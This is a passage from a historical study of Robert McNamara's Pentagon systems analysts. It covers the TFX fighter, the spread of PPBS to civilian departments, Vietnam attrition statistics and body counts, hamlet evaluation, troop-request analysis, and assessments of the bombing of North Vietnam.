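McNamara was willing to cancel weapons that a service badly wanted. The Air Force had received about half of the defence budget under Eisenhower, and McNamara thought its share should fall. He cancelled its planned bomber, the B-70. Fay recounts that the Air Force's supporters in Congress refused to accept this despite McNamara's statistics, and that leading members of the House Armed Services Committee backed down only after President Kennedy intervened in person. A President can intervene in only a few decisions, so the analysts' influence depended on which disputes he chose to enter.

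The TFX fighter, later called the F-111, went much worse. In 1961 the Air Force wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear or conventional bombs long distances, and the Navy wanted a fighter to defend its ships. McNamara decided that a single design could serve both and save $1 billion in development costs. According to TIME's *Defense*, both services objected that they needed separate aircraft, and they had powerful allies in Congress. McNamara then gave the contract to General Dynamics, although Boeing's design was cheaper and most military men thought it was better.

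In 1968 the Navy abandoned its version of the F-111, which performed poorly and did not suit aircraft carriers. The Air Force kept the plane but paid about five times the planned price for each one and bought far fewer than it had intended. If an air force plans to buy 500 aircraft at $3 million each, a fivefold price adds $6 billion to the bill, far more than a saving of $1 billion.

Enthoven said in 1967 that neither systems analysis nor McNamara had anything to do with the decision to build a joint aircraft. He also said that a joint aircraft was common sense and would meet the Navy's requirements. Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022) argues that he was wrong on every count. The claim about McNamara is hard to believe, since he had imposed the joint design on two unwilling services. Enthoven may have been right that his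 analysts had little to do with it, because in 1961 they were a small group in the comptroller's office. But his job was to test optimistic claims, so his confidence about the Navy's requirements, a year before the Navy pulled out, is hard to excuse.

Others put more of the blame on the services. The *New York Review of Books* called the services' requirements unrealistic and said that manufacturers had encouraged those requirements. The Air Force's tactical command, for example, wanted a fighter that could reach the Soviet Union without refuelling, partly to compete with SAC for the bombing mission. *The TFX Decision* (Talbot 1992) attributes the failure to the two services' different outlooks and the politics between them. These accounts are compatible with blaming McNamara. He had the authority to make the Air Force and the Navy share an aircraft, but they still wanted different things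 from it, and an estimate of the savings from sharing was of little use until somebody had decided what the aircraft was for.

### What the services objected to

The contract also raised the question of who should make such decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is the Stage Being Set for a Political Power Grab* (1963) accepted that McNamara was honest but objected to giving political appointees the final say over which weapons to buy, because they could use that power to reward their friends. Enthoven answered that the services had interests of their own. Every year the Air Force asked for more tactical aircraft, the Navy for more carriers, the Marine Corps for more aircraft of its own, and the Army for armed helicopters that did much of the same work. He thought it was healthy for each service to argue its case, but that the Secretary needed someone to give him the opposing arguments.

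The Joint Chiefs gave him a good example in 1968, when they agreed on a recommended force that would have cost $110 billion. The year before, the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion, and Congress had cut even that. No Secretary could have got Congress to fund the force the Chiefs recommended.

Officers also complained that numbers drew attention away from things that nobody could count. Enthoven replied that good arithmetic had the opposite effect, because a Secretary who did not have to sort out the figures had more time for those things. When a quantity was uncertain, his analysts ran the calculation with a low, a high and a most likely value. The uncertainty mattered only if the answer changed, in which case the Secretary might want to hedge against it. Enthoven said that analysis should be the "servant of judgment", and that his office aimed to avoid disasters and gross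 waste, since such problems had no best answer.

This view was more modest than his critics acknowledged, but it left out the power of framing the question. The assured destruction table had columns for people and industry but none for Soviet missiles destroyed, and many Air Force officers thought destroying those missiles was the purpose of the weapons. Once McNamara had accepted those columns, the Air Force could not win the argument with better calculations.

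American Heritage's *why military cant get figures right* says that the analysts, known as the "Whiz Kids", made enemies partly through their youth and occasional lack of tact, though they still influenced important spending decisions. McNamara was no more tactful, and refused to speak at military colleges because he did not consider them worthy academic institutions. Unlike Blackett's scientists, who had depended on the goodwill of the officers around them, Enthoven's analysts could do without it while McNamara was in charge, but they needed the services to carry out his decisions.

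Fay argues that PPBS did not even reduce the rivalry between the services. Congress controlled the money, so the services could draw up five-year plans without knowing how much they would get. They had good reason to include every expensive project they wanted, and little reason to give one up to pay for another.

### PPBS in the civilian departments

McNamara's analysts sometimes took on civilian questions. When coal producers and railways asked the government to restrict oil imports further, arguing that this would create jobs in the Appalachian coalfields, Enthoven and Hitch calculated the cost of each job. Electricity users in the north-east would have to pay at least $12,000 a year for every job created, and probably several times that. The analysts also expected nuclear power to make the question irrelevant within a few years. The government took no action on the proposal. This was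 close to what the analysts had recommended, and it did not require anyone to do anything.

President Lyndon Johnson was impressed by McNamara's methods, and in August 1965 he announced that the civilian departments would have to adopt PPBS too. The Bureau of the Budget told them to define their objectives, compare ways of meeting them and plan their spending several years ahead. In 1966 Johnson told assistant secretaries of defence that the money they saved could go to social programmes, such as one that had trained unemployed young men as underwater welders.

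Most departments produced the PPBS papers but kept making their budgets much as before. In June 1971, less than six years after the experiment began, President Nixon's budget office told departments they no longer had to submit the papers.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who studied government budgeting, explained in 1969 why President Johnson's order extending the Pentagon's budgeting system to civilian departments was failing. McNamara had been able to start quickly because RAND had spent a decade studying defence problems and had trained people to work on them. The services were used to planning, and McNamara understood the studies and wanted to use them. A department responsible for health or housing usually had none of these advantages. Johnson's order in effect told it to find better policies, and Wildavsky pointed out that nobody had a formula for doing that. The staff had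 to fill in the forms whether or not they had any analysis to put in them. Wildavsky favoured policy analysis, and wanted to separate it from the yearly budget so that a few capable people could study questions where they had a chance of being useful.

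## The ground war in Vietnam: attrition and its measurement, 1965 to 1968

In 1965, President Johnson ordered the civilian departments to adopt PPBS and sent an army to Vietnam. According to *Decisions Indecisions Visions and Revisions*, the United States had 23,300 advisers there in January and more than 184,000 troops by December. They were defending South Vietnam against the communist guerrillas of the Viet Cong and regular troops from North Vietnam. Their commander, General William Westmoreland, followed a strategy of attrition, trying to kill or disable enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Judging whether this strategy was working required counting, and the war became notorious for its statistics.

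Many people have blamed McNamara's analysts for this. Harry Summers, an army colonel, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that an economist's approach had pushed aside military thinking. He retold a bitter joke from the war's last years, in which officials in 1969 fed everything countable about the United States and North Vietnam into a Pentagon computer and asked when America would win. The answer came back at once that it had won in 1964. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith gave the opposite explanation, that the war had suffered from too little analysis. They wrote that their office had no important part in the main decisions and that the Joint Chiefs dismissed its informal studies.

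Judging between these accounts is hard without separating McNamara's liking for statistics, the reports from the field, and the work of Enthoven's office, because different people were responsible for each.

### McNamara's targets

McNamara cited figures about Vietnam well before his analysts studied the war. On his first visit, in 1962, he told a reporter that every quantitative measurement showed the United States was winning. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, he and the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, gave Westmoreland goals for the year. One was to be inflicting losses by December as fast as the enemy could field men. McNamara's memoir, *In Retrospect*, describes attrition as Westmoreland's strategy. It also records that McNamara had recommended about 200,000 more troops, while warning that they would probably not tightly limit what the enemy could do.

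Enthoven's office had little to do with this. He said in 1968 that he lived "several years in the future", planning forces and weapons, and stayed out of current crises. His war work in 1966 included monthly trips to Hawaii to check that factories were making enough bombs. He remembered having only two real conversations with President Johnson. At the second, a lunch in 1967, Johnson asked a group of young officials with doctorates why intellectuals disliked him. Enthoven told him that the problem was mainly Vietnam and that he should explain the war better.

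The office began publishing regular studies of the war in January 1967, when about 380,000 American troops were already in Vietnam. It therefore cannot have persuaded the government to adopt attrition, although McNamara helped make attrition an official target. It is fairer to criticize the analysts for taking up the subject so late.

### How units counted the dead

A body count began after a fight, when the unit's officer or sergeant counted the enemy dead and radioed the number to his battalion. Each higher headquarters added up the reports it received until a total reached Saigon. The rules required him to include men of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried a weapon, so a dead farmer of the right age counted as enemy. The enemy carried away its dead when it could, so officers often added an estimate for bodies they had not seen. An infantry company and the aircraft supporting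 it could also both report the same death.

Usually nobody outside the unit checked its body count, and everyone who passed the figure on looked better if it was high. A battalion commander typically held his post for about six months, while his superiors compared his results with those of other battalions. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 per cent of those who replied said that the body count was often inflated. Captured weapons gave a rough check. In one operation of 1968 and 1969, an American division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported deaths.

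Enthoven's analysts tried to trace reported enemy losses back to the fighting, in work reprinted in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975). They read commanders' reports on 77 operations from 1966, in which units claimed to have killed or captured 9,458 enemy soldiers. The reports accounted for only 38 per cent of these losses. The rest may have been real, since many reports were vague, but no one in Washington could confirm them.

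Even counts of American dead could mislead. *The War in Numbers* describes the weekly and monthly totals as quite accurate, but the daily figure included only deaths whose paperwork had already reached the right office in Saigon. Johnson probably did not realise that the daily figure was often well below the true number.

McNamara's staff knew that reports overstated enemy losses. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the secret history of the war that he commissioned in 1967, argues that the bias was "reasonably consistent", so the trend in reported losses was still informative. That would be true only if the pressure to report bodies stayed the same. If commanders came to care more about the count, it would rise even if the fighting did not change.

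Measuring attrition also required comparing the enemy's losses with its total strength, or order of battle. In 1967 the CIA and Westmoreland's staff argued for months about whether to include part-time village militia in that total. The staff won in September, and the official estimate left the militia out. But the body count still included militiamen killed by American troops, so their deaths could be subtracted from a total that had never included them.

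### How advisers rated the hamlets

The American effort centred on two policies, attrition and pacification. Pacification was the attempt to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) pairs the order of battle with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which officials created to measure progress in pacification.

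From January 1967, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet once a month, from A (best) to E (worst). He used nine indicators of security, such as Viet Cong activity nearby, and nine of development, such as schools and health care. A computer in Saigon averaged the grades for more than 12,000 hamlets. Officials counted people in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure" and put hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled in a separate category.

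Averaging could hide poor security. A hamlet that got a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators averaged a C, and its people counted as relatively secure. A new school and clinic could move a hamlet into that group without making it any safer.

The adviser was also grading the results of his own work. He might have dozens of hamlets to cover and speak no Vietnamese, so he relied on the district chief, who had his own reasons to report progress. The adviser could tell whether guerrillas had attacked a hamlet more easily than he could find out whom its people supported. During Operation Fairfax, near Saigon, three American battalions stayed months longer than planned, and most of the local Viet Cong organisation left the area. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* reports that the inhabitants were reserving judgement until they knew whether it had gone for good.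 While the Americans remained, a hamlet there could earn good security grades without being any more loyal to the government.

The hamlet ratings were still better evidence than the body count, because an adviser or inspector could go back and check them. They could also fall, as they did after the enemy's offensive early in 1968, when the share of the population rated relatively secure dropped to about 60 per cent from about 67 per cent at the end of 1967. In 1970 officials had advisers answer factual questions instead of assigning grades, and a computer turned the answers into grades.

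### Losses against replacements

On 18 March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops than the ceiling of about 480,000 that Washington had already approved under a plan called Program 4. He wanted at least 84,000 more, his "minimum essential" force, and ideally about 200,000. The request surprised Enthoven's staff, who thought they had made it clear that he would have to give a detailed justification for any increase. They found that the request relied on unmeasured goals, such as destroying enemy bases and extending government control, with no calculation they could check.

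The office made its own calculation, which *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* reproduces. Intelligence agencies and Westmoreland's headquarters agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The analysts then projected weekly enemy losses from all causes for each size of American force:

| Assumed loss rate | Program 4 (about 480,000) | Minimum request (about 560,000) | Full request (about 680,000) |
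|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1967, the peak | 3,188 | 3,404 | 3,696 |
| Average for 1966 | 2,121 | 2,265 | 2,460 |

At the peak rate, the full request would push enemy losses 431 a week above what the enemy could replace, or about 22,000 a year. The enemy had roughly 280,000 men, counting irregulars, so eliminating them would take more than 12 years. With the minimum request, the excess would be only 139 a week, and eliminating them would take almost 39 years.

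At the 1966 rate, none of the forces in the projection would reach the break-even point of 3,265 enemy losses a week. Adding 200,000 Americans raised enemy losses by only about 340 a week, because the analysts assumed that losses would rise in proportion to the size of the whole allied army, most of which was South Vietnamese. On that assumption, breaking even would take about 680,000 extra Americans, more than three times Westmoreland's full request.

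Even this calculation was generous to Westmoreland. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, American forces grew by 23 per cent, but enemy losses rose by only 13 per cent. The analysts also assumed that the reported losses were accurate. If true losses at the peak were 20 per cent lower than reported, the full request would have produced about 2,960 enemy losses a week, which is below break-even.

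The figure of 3,265 was much less certain than it looked. If the enemy could replace only 3,100 men a week, the forces Westmoreland already had were inflicting greater losses than that early in 1967. Robert Komer, an adviser at the White House, suspected that the war had already reached this "cross-over" point. But official figures for the first 12 weeks of the year showed nearly 25,000 enemy losses, and arrivals from the North exceeded those losses by almost 4,000. A CIA memorandum of August 1967, published by the State Department (1967), estimated that nearly 10,000 of an accepted total of 53,000 infiltrators in 1966 were lost on the way. These estimates were too rough to settle whether losses were a few per cent above or below the limit.

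### Who started the fighting

Enthoven therefore put more weight on another claim, that the enemy largely decided how many men it lost. The analysts took detailed accounts of 56 fights in 1966, each involving at least a platoon, and classified them by how they had begun:

| How the fight began | Fights |
|---|---|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 |
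| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
| Americans ran into a dug-in enemy they had not properly located | 7 |
| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they had located | 3 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 |

The enemy had the advantage of surprise in 44 of the 56 fights (the first four rows). If it could start most of the fights, it could presumably also choose to fight less often. Enthoven thought the enemy could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the size of the American force, which would leave it more than 1,200 replacements a week to spare.

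The sample was small and came from fights that writers had thought worth recording in detail. The Army's own study of a different set of battles gave a similar figure: the enemy had started 88 per cent of them. The commanders' reports provided weaker support. Among the enemy losses that analysts could classify, 62 per cent came in actions the enemy had sought, but those were only about a third of all the losses claimed.

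A guerrilla commander who chooses to attack may still lose far more men than he expected. In 1968 the analysts also tested who controlled losses by comparing changes in deaths with changes in each side's activity. Enemy and American deaths both rose and fell with the number of enemy attacks, which accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation. Allied operations showed little or no relationship with either side's deaths. Some link between enemy attacks and deaths is unsurprising, since attacks kill people on both sides. But that July enemy deaths fell sharply while allied operations were running at a very high level, which is hard to explain if Westmoreland controlled the pace of the fighting.

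Westmoreland's headquarters already knew that the enemy could avoid battle. General William DePuy, one of his senior officers, had said in a briefing in October 1965 that the more often search-and-destroy operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. Enthoven wrote to McNamara on 4 May 1967 that the result of his study should hardly be surprising. Enthoven was surprised, however, that the command had ignored it when deciding how many troops it needed.

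Enthoven thought Hanoi was deliberately keeping its losses low enough to bear but high enough to tempt the Americans into sending more men, until the American public turned against the war. He described the war as a race between the growth of a South Vietnamese nation that could survive on its own and the decline of support in the United States. He thought more American troops would speed up that decline and do little to help the South Vietnamese nation grow. He recommended keeping to the Program 4 troop ceiling, cutting costs for a long war, and giving the South Vietnamese army better support. In the last quarter of 1966, each American battalion had received about 500 hours of helicopter support a month, compared with 120 for the equivalent South Vietnamese unit.

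Some of the office's reasoning was as crude as anything it criticised. In an appendix to Enthoven's memorandum, it calculated that the Program 4 force, some of which had yet to arrive, was 28 battalions larger than Westmoreland needed. Because 46 mobile American and allied battalions had faced 151 enemy battalions without losing a battle, it concluded that one battalion was enough for every three of the enemy's. But the enemy had not been trying to win big battles everywhere at once, and might try to later. The same argument about who held the initiative should have made the analysts more cautious about this ratio.

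### From 200,000 troops to 47,000

Enthoven took his memorandum to McNamara on 1 May, about six weeks after the request. McNamara hardly needed persuading. In October 1966 he had advised Johnson to level off at 470,000 troops, in a memorandum reprinted in *Reading the American Past*. Before Enthoven arrived, McNamara had also asked another assistant secretary, John McNaughton, to draft a paper for the President with much the same political argument. Enthoven's figures strengthened McNamara's view, and McNamara asked for more detail on the enemy's control of its losses.

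The office's estimate of available troops had more effect on the outcome. On 5 May the office told McNamara that the services could provide an estimated 66,000 of the 186,000 ground troops in Westmoreland's full request without calling up the reserves or taking units from Europe. The Army then said that it could provide somewhat more if it got equipment faster, and later in the month Enthoven raised his estimate for the Army alone to 84,000.

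In July McNamara flew to Saigon, where he heard the usual briefings. On the last evening he sat down after dinner with Westmoreland and Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams. They started from the number of troops available without the reserves, subtracted about 14,000 military jobs that civilians might take over, and arrived at an increase of roughly 45,000. Johnson announced a new ceiling of 525,000 in August. The final plan added about 47,000 troops and moved nearly 7,000 jobs to civilians:

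| | Extra American troops |
|---|---|
| Westmoreland's full request | about 200,000 |
| Westmoreland's minimum request | about 84,000 |
| Added in the approved plan | about 47,000 |
| McNamara's preference, according to the *New York Times* | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Enthoven's recommendation | none |

Westmoreland got about a quarter of the troops he wanted and kept his strategy. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* attributes this limit mainly to Johnson and his advisers' fear of the political consequences of calling up the reserves. They knew where that limit lay from Enthoven's estimate of how many men were available. Enthoven's argument that sending more would not help may have strengthened McNamara's resistance, but it did not determine the number.

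Enthoven's office had more success with a smaller request. Victor Heyman, who ran its Southeast Asia work, visited Vietnam early in May and found that the Army's supply command was due to reach 70,000 men, the equivalent of nearly five divisions. Of the 322,000 soldiers in the Army's planned force, only 66,000 were in the battalions that did most of the ground fighting. Heyman recommended delaying any more supply units until the Joint Chiefs had reviewed the matter, and McNamara agreed.

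The government could also move quickly to send more troops. In September 1967 the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that he had been asked what reinforcements could reach Vietnam before Christmas, and before the New Hampshire presidential primary on 12 March. By 22 September McNamara had approved flying out about 4,500 men of the 101st Airborne Division two months early, without any analyst having to prove that they would change the course of the war.

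### Three hundred and fifty copies a month

Enthoven's argument also circulated outside McNamara's office. In May 1967 a version appeared in the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, which the office published in fifty issues between January 1967 and January 1972. It sent about 350 copies of each issue to the services, the headquarters in Hawaii and Saigon, the State Department, the CIA and the White House. "The Strategy of Attrition" described the 56 fights and warned that attrition could not succeed if the enemy chose to avoid combat and American tactics stayed the same.

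Every issue carried a notice on its first page that it was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense. The disclaimer allowed the analysts to print unfinished work and invite criticism. In the summer of 1967 they published an article comparing small long-range patrols with search-and-destroy operations, and then ran rebuttals in the next two issues. Thayer, who edited the collected volumes, thought such exchanges improved the studies and stopped agencies from duplicating each other's research.

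In a November 1968 survey, 52 of the 55 recipients who replied called the periodical useful, and the average copy had nearly five readers. The State Department based a note to the Secretary of State on one article. An official in Saigon called it the best analytical periodical on Vietnam, but added that it had little competition. Other readers complained that it gave "distorted impressions" and that its wide circulation made it look as if McNamara had approved the contents. In May 1968 the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote that he wanted its distribution to continue.

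Enthoven had direct access to McNamara, and his staff's work reached many of the people running the war. But an officer in Saigon who read "The Strategy of Attrition" and agreed with it could not change the strategy, and Westmoreland, who could, had not asked for the study. Enthoven told American Heritage in the 1980s that Westmoreland did not think he needed hard scientific evidence about which operations worked, and compared him to surgeons who avoid careful evaluation because it might show that their operations do no good. Blackett's scientists had worked for the commander whose tactics they were studying, whereas Enthoven's staff worked for a civilian in Washington and concluded that Westmoreland's whole approach could not succeed.

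### Clifford's review

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities across South Vietnam. They suffered enormous losses and held almost none of their gains, but Americans who had been hearing about progress were shocked. In late February General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, returned from Vietnam with a request for about 206,000 more troops. This was almost the same number as Westmoreland's full request a year earlier, and Johnson could not meet it without a large call-up of reserves. He asked Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer who was about to replace McNamara, to review the request.

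Enthoven's office wrote one of the papers for the review, pointing out that with half a million troops in Vietnam, and after years of bombing, the government's control of the countryside was back to roughly where it had been in mid-1965. Clifford later recalled asking the Joint Chiefs whether 206,000 men would be enough, how many more the war might take, and whether the enemy could match the increase. Nobody could assure him that the troops would be enough, and the enemy probably could match them. Clifford's questions were close to those Enthoven had been asking since the previous spring.

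But the report that Clifford's group gave Johnson on 4 March was cautious. It recommended sending about 22,000 men soon and calling up reserves, and it deferred decisions on the rest of the request and on strategy. The *New York Times* revealed the troop request on 10 March. Two days later Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, nearly beat Johnson in the New Hampshire primary, and Robert Kennedy then entered the race. Foreign holders of dollars rushed to exchange them for gold, which made the war's cost harder to ignore. Late in the month a group of respected former officials, most of whom had supported the war in November, advised Johnson to begin disengaging. On 31 March he announced a partial halt to the bombing of the North, a reinforcement of only 13,500 men, and his decision not to seek another term.

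The timing suggests that the offensive and its political and financial consequences forced the change, and that analysis mostly supplied reasons for it. Enthoven had given a receptive Secretary of Defense essentially the same argument ten months earlier, and the government had still added 47,000 troops. Analysis probably had more effect on Clifford himself. He had supported the war, and he learned by questioning the military that it had no convincing answer for Congress or the public. He might have taken longer to reach that view without the office's work, but even then Johnson seems very unlikely to have sent 206,000 more men after the New Hampshire vote.

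The CIA's *The Attrition of Vietnamese Communist Forces, 1968-1969* assumed that the enemy would lose 800 men a day from all causes, or 5,600 a week, far more than the 3,265 a week it was supposed to be able to replace. A general in March 1968 could have argued from these figures that attrition was finally working. But the CIA chose 800 as a compromise between what the enemy would lose if it returned to a long guerrilla war and what it would lose if it kept attacking, so the estimate still depended on the enemy's decision. Enthoven's analysts calculated that even at the loss rates of early 1968, the enemy could continue for at least three more years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The Attrition Study*, prepared with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated that the North could also send south about 50,000 more troops in organised units.

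The North Vietnamese later reduced their attacks but kept fighting, which supports Enthoven's case against attrition. His alternative did less well. From 1969 President Nixon withdrew American troops and built up the South Vietnamese army, much as Enthoven had wanted in 1967. By then the public support Enthoven had hoped to preserve was largely gone, and in April 1975 North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon.

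## The bombing of North Vietnam: sound assessments and delayed action

While Westmoreland fought his war of attrition in South Vietnam, American aircraft were bombing the North. President Johnson approved the bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, in February 1965 and ended it in the autumn of 1968. McNamara received Enthoven's case against attrition only in 1967, but he heard doubts about the bombing within months of its start. By the autumn of 1966 he shared most of them, yet the bombing went on for two more years.

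Officials never agreed on what the bombing was for. *Decisions Indecisions Visions and Revisions* lists several aims, including raising morale in the South, cutting the flow of men and supplies, and bringing the North Vietnamese government to negotiate. McNamara did not expect bombing to win the war by itself. He hoped it would signal American resolve and lead to a settlement before the United States had to send an army. In public, the administration mostly talked about stopping supplies.

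### A farming country with few factories

The theory of strategic bombing came from wars between industrial countries, but most North Vietnamese were rice farmers. *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, puts modern industry at about 12 per cent of a national product of $1.6 billion, or roughly $190 million a year. When the Joint Chiefs first drew up a target list, they found only eight industrial sites worth including. By the end of 1965 they had lowered their standards and listed 24, 18 of them power plants. North Vietnam made some mortars, grenades and small arms, but imported all its heavier weapons from the Soviet Union and China, where American aircraft could not attack the factories.

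Bombers could still attack the roads. In March 1966 the CIA reported that the routes through southern North Vietnam and Laos carried far less traffic than they could, and that repair crews reopened them quickly. Aircraft would have to hit the routes again every three days to keep them closed, which the agency thought would probably be impossible that year.

The CIA's views on the bombing were mixed, however. John McCone, its director until April 1965, had lobbied for heavier attacks while censoring his analysts' doubts about whether any bombing programme would work. The CIA report *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam*, which the agency released in 2004, found that the bombing had contributed little under the rules and force levels of 1965. That finding could support either stopping the bombing or changing the rules. Early in 1966 the agency pointed out that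 those rules protected almost 80 per cent of the North's modern industry. It argued for mining the ports and attacking the railways from China, which would make supplies more expensive to move but would not cut them off.

### The oil tanks

The Joint Chiefs thought North Vietnam's oil storage was a better target. The country had no oil wells or refineries. Nearly all its fuel came by sea through Haiphong, and 13 sites held 97 per cent of its storage capacity. In November 1965 the Chiefs predicted that attacking these sites would reduce the North's ability to move war supplies more than attacking any other single group of targets. McNamara resisted for months before agreeing.

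The raids began on 29 June 1966, and within a month they had reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the bulk storage. By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the raids had failed. Tankers anchored offshore and unloaded onto barges. More fuel arrived in drums, which the North Vietnamese could scatter and hide. The Pentagon's historians found no evidence that the North had ever run seriously short of fuel. The Chiefs were right that the tanks were easy to destroy, but they greatly overestimated how much the country needed them.

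Few predictions about the air war were tested so quickly, and the result seems to have changed McNamara's mind. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he never recommended another major escalation of the bombing. In January 1967 he told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South.

### The scientists' summer study

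That summer McNamara also received advice from JASON, a group of leading scientists who worked on defence problems through the Institute for Defense Analyses. The scientists concluded that the planners had overestimated the effects of bombing and underestimated how well people recover from it. Cherwell had made the same mistake about German morale in 1942. Research on earlier wars had shown that a direct attack on a society tends to increase support for its government and improve its ability to make repairs. They also found that the bombing had encouraged the Soviet Union to send more aid, which left Hanoi less dependent on China.

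The Pentagon's historians thought this study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. In August 1966 he received another CIA study he had requested, *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*, which found little prospect that the planned American effort would soon break Hanoi's determination.

A second JASON study, in December 1967, quantified the recovery. Since the bombing began, North Vietnam's allies had sent it about $1 billion in military aid and nearly $600 million in economic aid, over four times the value of what the bombs had destroyed. The scientists concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South.

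By 1968, between 475,000 and 600,000 civilians were repairing bomb damage, and another 110,000 people in the armed forces were on air-defence duty. But Enthoven's office calculated that normal population growth met 90 per cent of the North's need for manpower. The bombing also freed some workers, including 33,000 from wrecked industries and 48,000 women who had left the cities and could work on rural roads and bridges. An estimated 40,000 Chinese helped to maintain the roads and railways.

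The war in the South needed very few supplies from the North. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in June 1967, put them at $15 million to $20 million a year. This was less than 3 per cent of the estimated $720 million in aid that the Soviet Union and China had given the North in 1966. Even if the bombing had stopped nine-tenths of that aid, the remaining $72 million would have been more than three times the value of the supplies sent south, although the North needed much of it for itself.

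The Air Force had a serious objection to this kind of evidence. Supplies to the South had increased during the bombing but might have increased even more without it. Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, believed the bombing had reduced infiltration below what it would otherwise have been. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1966 that nobody could properly judge the air campaign apart from the fighting in the South, because the two were parts of one war. Airmen also blamed the restrictions. Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), the Air Force's history of the first two years, opens with the statement that the service had never operated "with so many restraints and to so little effect."

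These objections weaken the phrase "no measurable effect" more than they weaken the scientists' practical conclusion. The forces in the South needed so few supplies that even a large percentage reduction could leave them enough. That would change if the North fought with tanks and heavy artillery, which use far more fuel and ammunition. In October 1972, after the United States had mined the ports and resumed heavy bombing, the Senate study acknowledged that the campaign might considerably reduce the North's capacity for that kind of war.

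### A barrier of sensors and mines

The JASON scientists proposed an alternative to bombing the North. Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, remembers working out the basic scheme with five of them in one afternoon at the girls' school where they were meeting. Aircraft would scatter small mines and listening devices over the trails in Laos. When a truck passed or someone stepped on a mine, the devices would pick up the sound and radio it to a patrol aircraft. A control centre would work out where the traffic was and send bombers. The scientists expected to need about 20 million mines a month and estimated the cost at around $800 million a year.

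McNamara took up the idea in his October 1966 memorandum, which *Reading the American Past* reprints. He suggested using 10,000 to 20,000 troops to build and maintain a barrier near the 17th parallel, running from the sea across South Vietnam and the trails in Laos. Attack sorties against the North had risen from about 4,000 to 12,000 a month in less than a year, and he wanted to stop the increase.

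McNamara liked the barrier's technology, but he also had a political use for it. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, a chapter of *"I Made Mistakes"*, quotes the diary of John McNaughton, his closest adviser on Vietnam. McNaughton described him bouncing around a room full of maps, saying that with $2 billion he could build a barrier nobody would get through. The diary also shows that McNamara's staff had welcomed the idea that spring partly because the military hated it, and the military's opposition might force a debate about whether the bombing was working.

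In 1967 the Marines cleared ground south of the border and began building a line of strongpoints, which they never finished. The air-supported part, later called Igloo White, began operating over Laos at the end of that year. Computers at an air base in Thailand processed the signals from its sensors. It was supposed to replace the bombing but became an addition to it, giving the bombers more targets.

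In a government review in early 1969, American officials agreed that the attacks in Laos were destroying 20 to 35 per cent of the supplies passing through. The CIA and McNamara's former office estimated that the enemy in South Vietnam needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. To deliver 15 after losing 35 per cent, the North had to send about 23 truckloads a day.

Westmoreland's old headquarters also said it had kept two important roads blocked 80 per cent of the time. The civilians replied that the enemy used less than 15 per cent of the available road capacity. If a road could carry 100 trucks a day and the enemy needed to send 15, closing it four days in five would still leave room for an average of 20 trucks a day.

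### What prisoners told RAND

RAND tried to judge the enemy's will by asking captured and defecting Viet Cong why they fought. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell began the interviews in South Vietnam in 1964, after the Pentagon asked RAND who the Viet Cong were and what motivated them. Zasloff and Donnell described a disciplined movement whose members saw the war as a continuation of the struggle against French rule. Mai Elliott, who worked on the project, recounts in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) that McNaughton heard their briefing and remarked that the United States seemed to be on the losing side.

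Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defence, then took over the project. In 1965 he began reporting that air and artillery attacks were damaging Viet Cong morale, and that villagers often blamed the guerrillas for drawing the attacks. Officials received him warmly. He briefed generals and visiting politicians, and McNamara reportedly offered to increase the project's budget about tenfold after hearing him. According to one story, President Johnson carried a summary of Gouré's findings in his pocket.

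The stories rest largely on people's recollections, but in all of them Gouré got a better reception than Zasloff and Donnell. Johnson approved Rolling Thunder before Gouré had reported his results, so Gouré's optimism cannot have started the bombing, but it probably made the existing policy easier to defend. The interviews were weak evidence about bombing the North, since most of the people RAND questioned had experienced air attacks in the South. Defectors had already given up, so they could say little about the resolve of those still fighting. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read interviews from the same project and concluded that the Viet Cong would not break.

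McNamara's enthusiasm for Gouré in 1965 suggests that he did not always want bad news. He became more receptive to it only after his expectations had proved wrong.

### What McNamara told McNaughton

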